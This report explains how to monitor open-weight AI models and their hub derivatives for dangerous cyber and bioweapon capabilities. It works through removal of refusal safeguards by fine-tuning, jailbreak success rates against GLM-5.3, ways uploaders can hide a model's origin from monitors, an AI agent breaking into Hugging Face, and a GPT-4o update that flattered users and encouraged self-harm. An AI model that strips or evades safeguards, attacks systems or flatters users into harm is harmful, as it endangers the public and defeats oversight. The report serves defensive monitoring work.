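# Early-Warning Monitoring for Dangerous Capabilities in Open AI Models

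## Open models and why their spread calls for early warning

Early-warning monitoring for open AI models means watching public releases, and the modified copies people make from them, to notice quickly when a dangerous capability becomes available to people who lacked it before. The main dangers are help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, developers in their model reports and risk teams at government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled terror attack of this kind as a credible concern.

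The developer of a closed model can do much of this monitoring alone because every request passes through its own computers. Once a developer publishes an open model, other people can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see the requests.

### Weights, hubs and derivatives

A trained language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the scientific evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the weights exist, copying them costs almost nothing. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone can then run the model on their own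 machine, study it and change it.

People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This hardly matters for monitoring, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. The developer's country matters more. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, lists ten key open-weight releases since January 2025. Nine came from Chinese companies and one, gpt-oss, from OpenAI, so a monitor that covered only American developers would miss most of them.

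Users mostly find these files on model hubs, sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope that host models for download. Each entry on a hub is called a repository. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traces family trees in which one base model has many descendants, some with descendants of their own. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* sorts these derivatives into four types.

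A fine-tune is a model whose weights have been adjusted by further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for a purpose such as legal drafting or working in a particular language. An adapter has a similar effect but takes fewer resources to make. It leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a correction, so the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables of numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical pair of thin tables might hold 131,000, less than one percent of that. People can therefore share an adapter as a small file, which is useless without its base model. A merge combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. A quantized version stores each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes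 to about 35, roughly enough to run it on one good workstation instead of a server.

How accurately the hub records a model's lineage depends on the uploader, who names the base model. The hub infers the type of relation unless the uploader specifies it. The *Anatomy* study found that further down the family tree, model descriptions get shorter and rely more on automatically generated text, and licenses tend to become more permissive. Models two or more derivations from the original still account for 7% of Hugging Face downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

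### Why safeguards do not travel with the weights

After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text, so developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. This refusal behavior is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who has them can remove it by further training or by editing them. Some developers also release separate programs that filter inputs and outputs, but these are even easier to bypass because users can choose not to run them.

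It is hard to make a model's refusals last. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers from universities, companies and government, reports that the best protections added after initial training have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in tests by outsiders, which is very little training. Refusals can also erode by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

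Developers get better protection by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because the model never acquires the capability and there is much less for anyone to unlock. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this with two partners and report in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that filtering was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defenses added later. But Casper and colleagues point out that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when a user supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering is also difficult where the harmful and useful skills are nearly the same, as in hacking and computer defense.

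Removing a model's refusals mostly exposes capabilities that the base model already had. For a monitor, the seriousness of a copy with its safeguards removed therefore depends on how capable the base model is, ranging from a nuisance for a weak model to a possible emergency for a strong one.

### The chain a monitor watches

A dangerous capability typically spreads in six steps:

1. A closed model gains the capability.
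2. An open-weight model matches it.
3. Someone publishes a safeguard-removed derivative.
4. Someone repackages that derivative for cheap hardware.
5. Applications adopt it.
6. Misuse follows.

Outsiders usually learn that a closed model has gained a capability when its developer publishes test results. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had reached their early-warning thresholds, or that they could not rule this out. Models that a company uses only internally remain hidden from outsiders.

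The matching open-weight model comes out about four months later, by Mozilla's estimate, but the worst it can do is not publicly known. Few developers test for this before release and report the results. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported putting it through hostile fine-tuning before release.

Safeguard-removed derivatives are easy to find because many uploaders advertise them. Casper told an audience of safety researchers in late 2025, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that a simple search of Hugging Face turned up some 7,000. Unadvertised derivatives are harder to find, and an attacker who alters a model privately and never shares it leaves no public trace.

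Public derivatives deserve attention because potential users differ widely in skill and resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides them into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to well-resourced actors with computing power comparable to a developer's. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, and Z.ai, a leading developer whose own open-weight GLM models raise this problem. Only users in the upper tiers can alter the largest models, but once one of them publishes an altered version, everyone else can download it.

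Many people still lack the hardware to run the model at that point, so repackaging counts as a separate step. It is also one of the easiest steps to observe, because Hugging Face encourages uploaders to put compressed versions, meant for users with limited computing power, in separate repositories and link them to the original. Models that fit on cheaper hardware are less capable. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server is ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points below it.

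After that, models become harder to track. Hubs publish download counts, and services that route requests to many different models publish traffic rankings. Download counts don't measure use, and neither source covers models running on people's own computers. Misuse itself often stays hidden until a victim or an investigator finds it. The clearest case so far involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, Casper explained in the talk that the models run offline on the perpetrator's own device, leaving almost no opportunity to moderate or detect what they produce.

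The steps that are easiest to see come before the harm, so a monitor has to infer the later steps from the earlier ones. The order can also vary, and people may compress a model before anyone alters its safeguards. A capable attacker can go straight from a new open release to misuse in private, and a monitor that watches hubs would then detect only the release.

### Release is permanent, so warning buys time

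In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they had already downloaded.

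Hubs can take a repository down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, and the UK AI Security Institute counts this as a way to slow a model's spread. But determined users can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Licenses are even weaker. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet military users allegedly adopted them anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes from this episode that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public.

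Warning is useful even though an open model can't be recalled, because a society can still make itself harder to hurt. Companies that synthesize DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, software makers can patch vulnerabilities, hospitals can rehearse restoring their systems from offline backups, and governments can stockpile medicines. A warning gives them time to put these defenses in place.

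How much time defenders have to prepare depends on when an analyst warns them. Suppose a closed model shows a new capability in January and open-weight models run four months behind. A warning in January gives defenders until about May. If the analyst waits until someone releases a derivative with its safeguards removed, defenders have only until an attacker finds it, which could take days. The January warning is less certain, however, because the open model might arrive late or be less capable than expected.

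Tse and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of unacceptable risk. They consider a release unacceptable when the model's capability, the people who can get hold of it and the settings in which they can use it together outpace what society can absorb. On this view, weights that are too dangerous to publish one year could be tolerable the next if defenses have improved. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete research on whether most of these protective measures work against AI-related harms, so nobody can yet say with confidence how much safety a month of warning adds.

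Early warning can also influence a developer's next release. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations. A developer deciding whether to release a model that slowly needs evidence of what people did with the previous generation.

### What open weights are good for

Release is permanent and safeguards can be removed, but open models also have benefits, as Mozilla's examples show. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive records on their own premises instead of sending them to a supplier. In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, more respondents used open models (79%) than closed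 ones (71%).

Some safety research depends on openness too, because it requires looking inside a model, which a programming interface does not allow. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier. Defenders can adapt open models to look for vulnerabilities on their own networks. Lambert reports that supporters of open models also make a political argument, that people may not want a few companies to control such a powerful technology.

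Defenders of openness also judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools. This risk is small if the release only reproduces what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. The test is sound for a single release but works less well for a long series, because each release can add little enough risk to pass while the total grows. A monitor that compares each model only with the previous one would miss the same buildup.

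Most derivatives of open models are legitimate work, so a monitor that treats modification itself as suspicious will overwhelm its users with false alarms.

### What researchers have not yet solved

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, grouped by stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | How well filtering works for different kinds of harm; how to extend it across languages, media and model sizes; how training content gives rise to capabilities |
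| Training methods | Removing knowledge so that it stays removed; replacing specific information without side effects; preventing the use of harmful information that a model retrieves |
| Testing under tampering | Rigorous benchmarks; which modifications to use in worst-case estimates; finding effective attacks and defenses systematically; evaluating thousands of models |
| Staged release | Securing the private part of a model split between user and developer; making split models cheap enough to compete; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
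| Provenance | Watermarks that survive common modifications; tracing ancestry at scale; practical proof of how a model was trained |

Two of these directly hinder monitoring. The first is evaluating thousands of models, when even one thorough test under tampering takes substantial computing power. The second is tracing ancestry, which means working out from the weights which model descends from which, without trusting the uploader. Comparing two particular models already takes little computation, but covering a whole hub would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving every day. Existing methods also struggle with merges, which have several parents, and cannot reliably measure how much each parent contributed. They mostly don't cover distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs and shares none of its weights. An uploader who wants to hide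 a model's origins may well succeed. Watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model, don't easily solve this, since fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current ones undetectable.

In its 2025 post, the UK AI Security Institute instead emphasized that the main barrier to using provenance tools was likely to be building them into the hubs, and that imperfect tools could still be useful, as fingerprints are to the police. Adoption by hubs and further research may both matter. Better algorithms would not help much if no hub ran them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the durability of watermarks and the scaling-up of ancestry studies as research frontiers.

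Developers have published almost nothing on the subject. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most-downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten organizations and found no mention of provenance methods, though some developers may use them without saying so. Tse and colleagues say that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped, and for now they recommend indirect signals: publicly hosted derivatives, patterns of abuse on comparable closed systems, and warnings that organizations share with one another.

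## Deciding which events to watch for and who will act

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, according to NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy it. A monitor that reported every unusual upload would produce more reports than its readers could handle. Before choosing what to watch, its designers should ask who will receive each warning, what that person can do about it and how long that takes. If an event wouldn't change anyone's plans, analysts can log it for research without sending an alert.

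The time an action takes also determines how early the alert has to come. Suppose a company needs six weeks to fix a set of software flaws, and attackers typically start using a new model two weeks after it is published. An alert on the day of publication would come four weeks too late. The company needs an alert based on an earlier event, such as a closed model showing the same skill.

### Six events worth an alert

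Six kinds of event pass this test. Four are stages on the path from a new open model to its misuse. The other two are fine-tunes that make a model more dangerous than the original and new tools that make safeguards easier to remove.

| Event | Observable sign | Unit counted | Recipient | Available action | Time the action needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A base model crosses a capability threshold | Test results from the developer or a government | Base model | Cyber defenders, DNA-synthesis companies, governments | Patch software, tighten order screening, plan medical stockpiles | Weeks to months for patches and screening; years for new vaccines |
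| A safeguard-removed copy appears | An upload whose label or behavior shows that refusals are gone | Distinct set of altered weights | Hub, cyber defenders | Restrict or remove the repository; finish urgent patches | Hours to days for the hub; weeks for patches |
| A specialized fine-tune raises capability in a hazardous domain | A test score well above the base model's | Distinct fine-tune | Government evaluators, defenders in that domain | Check the result; reassess the base model's risk | About three weeks for a government test |
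| A repackaging makes the model run on cheap hardware | A compressed version that fits a cheaper class of machine | Model and hardware class | Defenders, threat analysts | Revise estimates of who could attack; bring defenses forward | Days to revise; weeks to act |
| A new tool makes safeguard removal easier | New software, then a jump in altered models | Tool | Developers of the next release | Test the next model against the tool; delay its weights | Weeks; months if the model needs retraining |
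| Use shifts toward abuse | Incident reports; criminal services built on the model | Incident or service | Police, likely targets, hosting companies | Block the service, warn targets, investigate | Hours to days for blocking; months for an investigation |

The times are rough planning figures, which the recipients should replace with their own. The three-week figure for a government test is based on *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published 22 days after the model's release.

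The choice of unit can greatly change how many events monitors count. If one person publishes a model with its safeguards removed and others compress it into twenty formats, a count of repositories shows 21 events, but only the original release changed how the model responds to harmful requests. Perhaps one of the compressed versions lets the model run on a home computer for the first time, which deserves its own alert, while the other nineteen mostly add convenience.

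A specialized fine-tune needs separate treatment because it can add skills that the base model lacked, so earlier tests of the base model can understate the danger. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Other people could train an existing open model in a similar way, though doing so for a very large model takes substantial computing power.

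A new tool for removing safeguards matters because it can affect many models at once. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models under one common label for safeguard removal, up from about 600 in 2024, and the process has recently become much more accessible. The total number of models has also grown, so better tools may explain only part of the rise. The sites that host these tools are unlikely to take them down. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit direct support for unlawful attacks but exempt software that also has a legitimate use, and researchers use removal tools too. An alert about a new tool is therefore more useful to developers who have not yet released their next model than to hosting sites.

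Abuse of a model often becomes visible through a service built on it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly use uncensored models as hidden backends for malicious services. An analyst may find an advertisement for such a service long before learning which model it runs on.

### A case definition for safeguard-removed copies

Health agencies write case definitions so that clinics in different places count a disease the same way. A patient with typical symptoms might be a suspected case, and a laboratory result might confirm it. The same approach works for model uploads. The following definition covers the second event in the table.

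| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | A safeguard-removed derivative of a listed base model becomes available for public download. |
| Listed base model | An open-weight model that has reached the monitor's stated threshold for help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. |
| Unit | One distinct set of altered weights. Compressed copies belong to the same case. An adapter counts, because anyone can download its base model. |
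| Date of event | The day the files first became downloadable, even if analysts found them later. |
| Suspected | The uploader names a listed base model and describes the derivative as uncensored or similar; or a routine spot check finds a derivative answering requests that its base model refuses. |
| Probable | The case meets the rule for "suspected", the files are complete, and a weight fingerprint shows that they descend from the listed model and differ from it. |
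| Confirmed | The case meets the rule for "probable". In a controlled test the derivative answers at least 80% of a fixed set of harmful requests, of which the base model answers fewer than 20%. It also keeps at least 90% of the base model's score on the relevant capability test. |
| Not a case | Unaltered copies, empty repositories, and derivatives that fail the controlled test. |

The percentages are illustrative. The capability condition is included because altering a model can damage it, and a copy that answers every request badly is of little use to an attacker. The comparison with the base model distinguishes danger added by the alteration from danger the original already posed. For example, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the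 time. A copy of such a model with its safeguards removed saves an attacker some effort, but most of the danger was already present in the original release.

Some repositories require users to accept conditions before downloading the files, but if the hub then grants access automatically, the copy should count as public. The definition also leaves out the uploader's intentions, which analysts can rarely establish. Someone may remove a model's refusals for research or by accident, and the files will work equally well for an attacker.

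### What hubs can do, and what they have done

Hubs can act faster than anyone else, and Hugging Face has given itself broad powers. Its rules, archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company can remove a repository, disable access to it or suspend the account. Older Hugging Face guidance also lists milder steps, such as making a model less visible in feeds or requiring users to request access.

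The word "designed" makes this rule hard to apply. A confirmed case under the definition above doesn't automatically break the rule, because a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for attacks. Gorwa and Veale (2023) argued in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that AI systems are unusually hard for platforms to govern because they can contain harmful content and also serve as open-ended tools. A moderator can judge an illegal image by looking at it, but the harm a tool does depends on who uses it.

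Hugging Face has removed models inconsistently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reported that in early October 2026 the company took down a GLM-5.3 derivative whose uploader openly marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Other safeguard-removed models from the same uploader stayed up, as did models that other people marketed for attacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. The company did not respond when asked why it had removed only the one. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that when journalists sent the company the addresses of deepfake pornography models in 2025, it removed only some of them.

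A monitor's operators therefore can't assume that a hub will act on an alert. They should agree with the hub in advance on criteria and a private contact. The ordinary reporting button is a poor channel for the most dangerous models because it opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. A detailed report there could point attackers to the model they want.

Removal is still an obstacle for casual users, but removing every permissive model would also deprive defenders of useful tools. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, commercial models blocked the company's requests for help analyzing the attack. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The episode shows why defenders value models that refuse less, although this was not a copy with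 its safeguards removed.

The sale to Nvidia makes the hub's future policy harder to predict. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reported that Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and not to require its own hardware. Nvidia also said it could help improve safety and model evaluation, but it announced no new moderation rules. The company could easily pay for automatic testing of uploads. But it is the largest contributor of open models to the site and sells the chips that run them, so it has commercial reasons to keep the rules permissive.

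### Developers and the three risk zones

A developer has more options before it publishes its weights than anyone has afterward. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by the American developer Thinking Machines, commits the company to staging releases, supporting defenders, and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports.

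The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai sorts models into three zones, each with its own response. A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and the versions people could make from it, including uncensored ones. The developer then publishes the weights with documentation and watches for effects through whatever feedback it can get. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if developers and hubs take further measures. The developer might release the model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer the model through its own servers while it decides whether to release the weights. A model is in the red zone if it crosses one of the framework's red lines, which cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The developer then suspends its release.

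Tse and colleagues consider the yellow zone the hardest for open-weight models, because only a closed model can stay in use behind identity checks and filters. They therefore want lower capability thresholds for open releases, and they want each model judged by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning.

A model can also enter the red zone after release. The developer can't withdraw it by then, so under the framework the response must shift to the wider ecosystem. Monitoring could provide evidence that a model has entered the red zone, for instance by finding a fine-tune that exceeds the worst case the developer had tested. Tse and colleagues see hubs and the companies that run models for others as the main remaining places for identity checks and usage monitoring. But they acknowledge that restrictions on an original model often fail to carry over to re-uploaded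 derivatives. They also consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harm. A monitor's operators would need to decide in advance who can declare a published model red and whom to contact next.

The framework cites GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged access, but Fasano and colleagues say that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to look for independent tests. The two weeks of staged access gave security partners some time to prepare but did not give the model durable protections.

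### Defenders, DNA companies and governments

Cyber defenders need warnings specific enough to act on. If a hospital's security team learns that a downloadable model can now exploit a particular kind of browser flaw, they can decide which updates to install first and which systems to disconnect if they can't update in time. A general warning that open models are getting better at hacking doesn't help them make those decisions.

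If tests showed that an open model could help people disguise an order for dangerous DNA, synthesis companies could adjust their screening software and send more orders to human reviewers. This would protect only against attacks that depend on buying DNA from a company that screens. Warnings about chemical weapons would need to go to others, such as suppliers of the ingredients.

Governments can reach all these groups and also pressure hubs. In July 2026 the campaign group AI Forensics found that seven of the nine most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced a fake nude from a simple request. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. Covering this one problem took three referrals,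 which suggests that a monitor's operators should find out beforehand which office has the power to act.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a single US channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. Finders, such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers, would report the capabilities they discover to a coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass them to defenders, including government agencies and AI companies, who would act on them. Working groups for each type of risk would check reports and prepare responses, and the most severe threats would go to the president and the National Security Council.

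The memo put the coordinator's initial budget at $8 million a year, enough for fifteen staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The memo's forecast that most early reports would come from five to ten leading companies fits closed models much better than open ones. People who upload models with safeguards removed won't report themselves, so an outside monitor would have to act as the finder. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags indicating missing safeguards. The monitor would have to group its findings, because one report per model would be more than six times the coordinator's maximum annual workload.

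The plan lost some of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order under which the bureau received companies' safety reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested voluntary reporting agreements, or an independent clearinghouse at an organization such as MITRE, which runs research centers for the government. They also proposed starting with a simple "fire alarm" for large jumps in capability, and moving to continuous monitoring if the evidence of danger grew. At the time, they saw no immediate concern about the most advanced models. The case for continuous monitoring is much stronger now that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own.

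### The objection that nothing can be done

Warnings are worth paying for even though nobody can recall a model's weights after release. A column in Lawfare, an American publication on national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private computer systems. To do that well, officials need to know which capabilities are about to spread and how soon.

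Some evidence suggests that advance notice helps. When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, it first gave access to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 matched that kind of capability within about five months. The vulnerabilities still had to be fixed after they were found, and this head start came from a developer holding back its own model rather than from anyone monitoring a hub. Alerts about open releases come later and leave less time, but defenders who know that an attack tool has become public can still prioritize the remaining repairs.

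For biological threats, the objection is much harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that capable models could quickly help people weaponize pandemic viruses, while defending against them would take several years even in the best case. If open models follow closed ones by a few months, an alert about either release would come too late to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Governments would have to start that work based on forecasts. An alert could still speed up measures that take less time, such as stricter DNA screening or distributing existing protective equipment.

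By October 6, 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, according to Blanco's Spanish-language account of an essay by Nathan Lambert (*GLM-5.3*, 2026). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly known attack is weaker evidence about the value of warning, because the head start may have helped, attackers may have needed more time, or victims may not have known which model the attackers used.

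## Measuring a warning system: sensitivity, false alarms and lead time

Operators can judge a monitor by measuring what share of real events it finds, how many of its alerts are wrong and how much time it gives defenders. Waiting to see whether an attack follows each alert is not enough, because serious attacks are rare and a good warning may be why one fails. Health agencies have faced the same problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from two documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

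### What health agencies measure

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001) explains how to evaluate any system that gathers health data in order to act on it. Evaluators describe the system's purpose and running costs, then examine nine attributes. Improving one attribute can make another worse, so the guidelines recommend concentrating on those that matter most for the system's purpose. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, 2004) adapts this approach to outbreaks. Fear of terrorism had led American health departments to build systems that searched data such as pharmacy sales and school absences for early signs of disease, but nobody had yet established how useful these systems were.

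The table below translates the nine attributes, plus cost, to model hubs.

| Attribute | Meaning in public health | Possible measure for a model hub |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cases, or of outbreaks, that the system detects | Share of safeguard-removed copies found; share of sudden waves of such copies found |
| Positive predictive value | Share of reported cases that are real | Share of alerts that turn out to meet the case definition |
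| Timeliness | Time between steps, from the start of an illness to the response | Hours from upload to collection, testing and alert |
| Representativeness | How well reported cases match all cases by time, place and person | Evenness of coverage across hubs, languages, file formats and model families |
| Data quality | Completeness and correctness of records | Share of derivatives that name a base model; share of those names that a weight fingerprint supports |
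| Flexibility | Ability to adapt to new needs at little cost | Days needed to add a new hub, base model or file format |
| Acceptability | Willingness of people and organizations to take part | Share of hubs that provide data; share of recipients who act on alerts |
| Stability | Reliable operation whenever people need the system | Hours per month in which collection stopped |
| Simplicity | Ease of operation | Number of steps and people between an upload and an alert |
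| Cost | Staff and money, including follow-up | Running costs, plus the cost of each false alarm and each miss |

Failures in the less prominent attributes can ruin the others without anyone noticing. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, looks for foreign outbreaks with Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a platform that gathers news reports, social media posts and other online material. Health agencies call this event-based surveillance because it starts from scattered reports of events instead of routine case counts. It is the closest medical equivalent to monitoring a model hub. In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) found that 21 of the institute's 56 chosen sources were delivering no articles, and that the platform had marked only five of those 21 as inactive.

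Nigeria's national system had a similar blind spot. It recorded no signals from two states over 20 months, and Beebeejaun, Elston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018*, suspected faulty search settings. When a hub produces no alerts for a week, the cause may likewise be a broken collector. Operators should therefore track the raw number of uploads from each hub and investigate when it drops, even if nobody is expecting an alert.

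German and colleagues point out that a monitor can miss many events and still track a trend, provided it misses about the same share each month. This condition is hard to meet. For example, some of the tenfold rise in Hugging Face models with a safeguard-removal label may come from more uploaders using the label, and an analyst who counted only labels couldn't tell how much.

Better identification can also reveal previously undetected events. After Minnesota laboratories began distinguishing genetic subtypes of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, health officials recognized outbreaks they would otherwise have missed. Weight fingerprints could do the same on a hub by linking twenty repositories with unrelated names to a single altered model.

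### The formulas, and why rare events defeat a good test

Every upload that a monitor examines falls into one of four groups. Let A be the number of real events it flags, B the number of harmless uploads it flags, C the number of real events it misses and D the number of harmless uploads it correctly leaves alone. The standard measures follow:

- Sensitivity = A / (A + C)
- Specificity = D / (B + D)
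- Positive predictive value = A / (A + B)
- Negative predictive value = D / (C + D)

Analysts can determine A and B by checking their own alerts. C is much harder to determine because it consists of events the monitor missed, so estimating it requires an independent source or planted test cases.

A hypothetical hub receives 10,000 uploads a day, of which 10 are real events. Its automatic screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. On an average day, the screen flags 9.5 of the 10 real events and 1% of the 9,990 harmless uploads, or 99.9 of them. Only 8.7% of the roughly 109 flagged uploads are therefore real events.

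Suppose analysts then put every flagged upload through a follow-up test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and send an alert only if both tests flag it. If the two tests' errors are independent, the follow-up keeps 90% of the 9.5 real events and 2% of the 99.9 false alarms.

| Daily average | Screen alone | Screen and follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads flagged | 109.4 | 10.5 |
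| Real events among them | 9.5 | 8.55 |
| False alarms | 99.9 | 2.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.7% | 81% |
| Overall sensitivity | 95% | 85.5% |
| Real events missed | 0.5 | 1.45 |

The follow-up test removes almost all the false alarms but nearly triples the number of missed events. That trade is almost certainly worthwhile for nuisance models, but when a model could help someone build a biological weapon, analysts might prefer to examine all 109 flags by hand.

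The same calculation works for any hub if p stands for the share of uploads that are real events:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The calculation is easier to follow as odds. Before any test, the odds that an upload is a real event are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 for the screen, raising them to roughly 1 to 10.5. A positive follow-up test multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, raising them to about 4.3 to 1, or a probability of 81%.

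The formula also shows that raising the screen's specificity would improve its positive predictive value more than raising its sensitivity. Increasing sensitivity from 95% to 100% would raise the predictive value only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Increasing specificity from 99% to 99.9% instead would raise it to 49%.

The assumption that the two tests make independent errors matters a great deal. If the screen flags fiction-writing models because they answer violent prompts, a follow-up test with similar prompts would be wrong about the same models. If the follow-up test wrongly confirmed 20% of the screen's false alarms instead of 2%, only 30% of the final alerts would be real. The follow-up test should therefore examine something different, such as the model's weights or its actual skill at a dangerous task.

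The Youden index, a common summary figure equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, can mislead here. *The early warning and response systems in Syria* uses it to assess alert thresholds for outbreaks. In the example, the screen alone scores 0.94 and the two checks together score 0.85, even though more than nine in ten alerts from the screen alone are false. The index gives the two error rates equal weight, although harmless uploads outnumber real events by 999 to 1.

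Negative predictive value has the opposite problem, because it looks good for almost any monitor. Buehler and colleagues want agencies to estimate this value whenever they justify a system by the reassurance it provides. The screen in the example has a negative predictive value of 99.995%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would still score 99.9%. Anyone who wants to reassure the public that no dangerous copy is circulating needs evidence that the monitor would have caught one.

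### What real systems achieve

Health agencies see ratios of false signals to real events similar to the hypothetical ratio for uploads. Over ten months, Nigeria's system produced 43,631 raw signals, mostly from software that searched the internet for disease names. Staff escalated 138 of these to senior officers and recorded 63 as verified events, about one for every 693 raw signals. The verified events made up 46% of the escalated signals, but Beebeejaun and colleagues found follow-up records for only 72 of the 138. Of those 72, 88% were verified. Because of the poor record-keeping, the positive predictive value could lie anywhere in a wide range. A monitor's operators can avoid this problem by logging the outcome of every alert.

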